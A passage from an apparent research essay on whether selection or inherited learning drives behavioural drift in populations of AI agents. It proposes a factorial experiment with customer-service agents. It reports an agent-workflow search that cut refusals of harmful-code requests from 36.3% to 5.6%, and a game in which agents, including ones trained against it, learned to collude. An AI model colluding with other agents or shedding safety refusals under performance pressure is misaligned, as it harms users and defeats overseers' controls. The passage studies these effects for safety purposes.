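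### Mixed cases

One of Shao and colleagues' experiments does involve selection among variants. A program called AFlow tried new ways of organising a coding agent's work over 20 rounds, and the experimenters kept the one that did best on coding tests. The agent refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code under the original arrangement and 5.6% under the winning one.

The winner had the model make three separate attempts and then combined them or chose among them. This suggests a simple explanation. If the attempts were independent, and the last step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did:

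0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

That is close to the observed 5.6%. The attempts can't have been fully independent, because some requests are more obviously harmful than others, so the close match is partly luck. Even so, trying every request three times would both improve coding and weaken refusals. Selection then favoured the arrangement for its coding, and the loss of refusals came with it. A selectionist model that tracked only coding scores would have predicted which arrangement won, but not the loss of refusals. To find out how much selection contributed, we would need the refusal rates of the arrangements that AFlow rejected.

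Han and colleagues' game for eight agents is harder to classify. In each round, every agent decided whether to collude. If enough did, each colluder's money grew by 20%; otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. All eight could see everyone's past choices and their results. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion tended to spread over three rounds, even among agents trained to avoid it. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell to nearly zero.

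The number of agents never changed, and richer agents didn't get more copies, so there was no selection among agents. But more profitable strategies became more common, which could count as selection among strategies under Lewontin's conditions. It could also be ordinary learning, if each agent worked out from the results that collusion was profitable. Both explanations predict the same curves. Showing an agent the same results without saying which strategies other agents had chosen might help to distinguish the two explanations, because the agent would have nobody to copy.

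### An experiment that would decide

Inherited learning alone caused drift in the single lineages, and selection alone caused it in the image experiment. Ren et al. and Guo et al. varied selection among texts while inheritance continued. None of these studies switched both inheritance and selection on and off among whole agents, which we would need to compare their effects.

The experiment would not be very expensive. It would use 16 customer-service agents that share one fixed model, each with its own file of notes. Some files would recommend being generous with refunds and others being strict, so that selection has differences to act on. In every generation, the agents would serve simulated customers, see their ratings and revise their notes. A separate test, which affects neither their ratings nor their notes, would track the share of unjustified refund requests that they grant.

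When selection is on, the eight highest-rated agents leave two successors each and the others leave none. When it is off, every agent leaves one. When write-back is on, a successor receives its parent's revised notes. When it is off, the successor receives the notes its parent started with. Agents learn during their own lives in all four versions.

| | Write-back off | Write-back on |
|---|---|---|
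| Selection off | No lasting change | Drift from inherited learning alone |
| Selection on | The files that earn the best ratings take over, then change stops | Both causes act |

Suppose that after ten generations the agents grant 10% of unjustified requests with neither selection nor write-back (inherited learning), 20% with selection alone and 45% with write-back alone. If they grant 50% with both, selection has added only five points to the rate with write-back alone. If they grant 85%, much of the change needed both causes, because their separate effects of 10 and 35 points would raise the rate to only 55%. The other 30 points would have come from selection spreading habits that agents had learned. Luck could produce differences like these in a single population, so each version should run perhaps 20 times.

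The experiment would measure how large acquired change is compared with the effect of selection, and Gabora's argument depends on that comparison. The experimenters could also switch selection off halfway through some runs. If the drift continued at the same speed, competition hadn't been driving it.

The same design would work for trained weights. *SIGMA* (2026) describes two ways to train a lineage on its own output. Each generation can restart from the original model, so that only the data carries changes forward, or continue from its parent's weights, so that the data and the weights both do. Adding both methods to the design would show whether a trait is passed on through the data or the weights.

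A weakness of the design described so far is that selection and learning both push towards generosity, because customers who like refunds give higher ratings for them. In the most informative version, the two would push in opposite directions. The agents would still learn generosity from customers' ratings, but the operator would copy the agents that had cost the company least, so selection would favour strict ones. If unjustified refunds became rarer, selection would be the stronger force, at least at that intensity. If they became more common, copying the least costly agents would not be enough, and the operator would have to change the ratings or stop passing on the notes.
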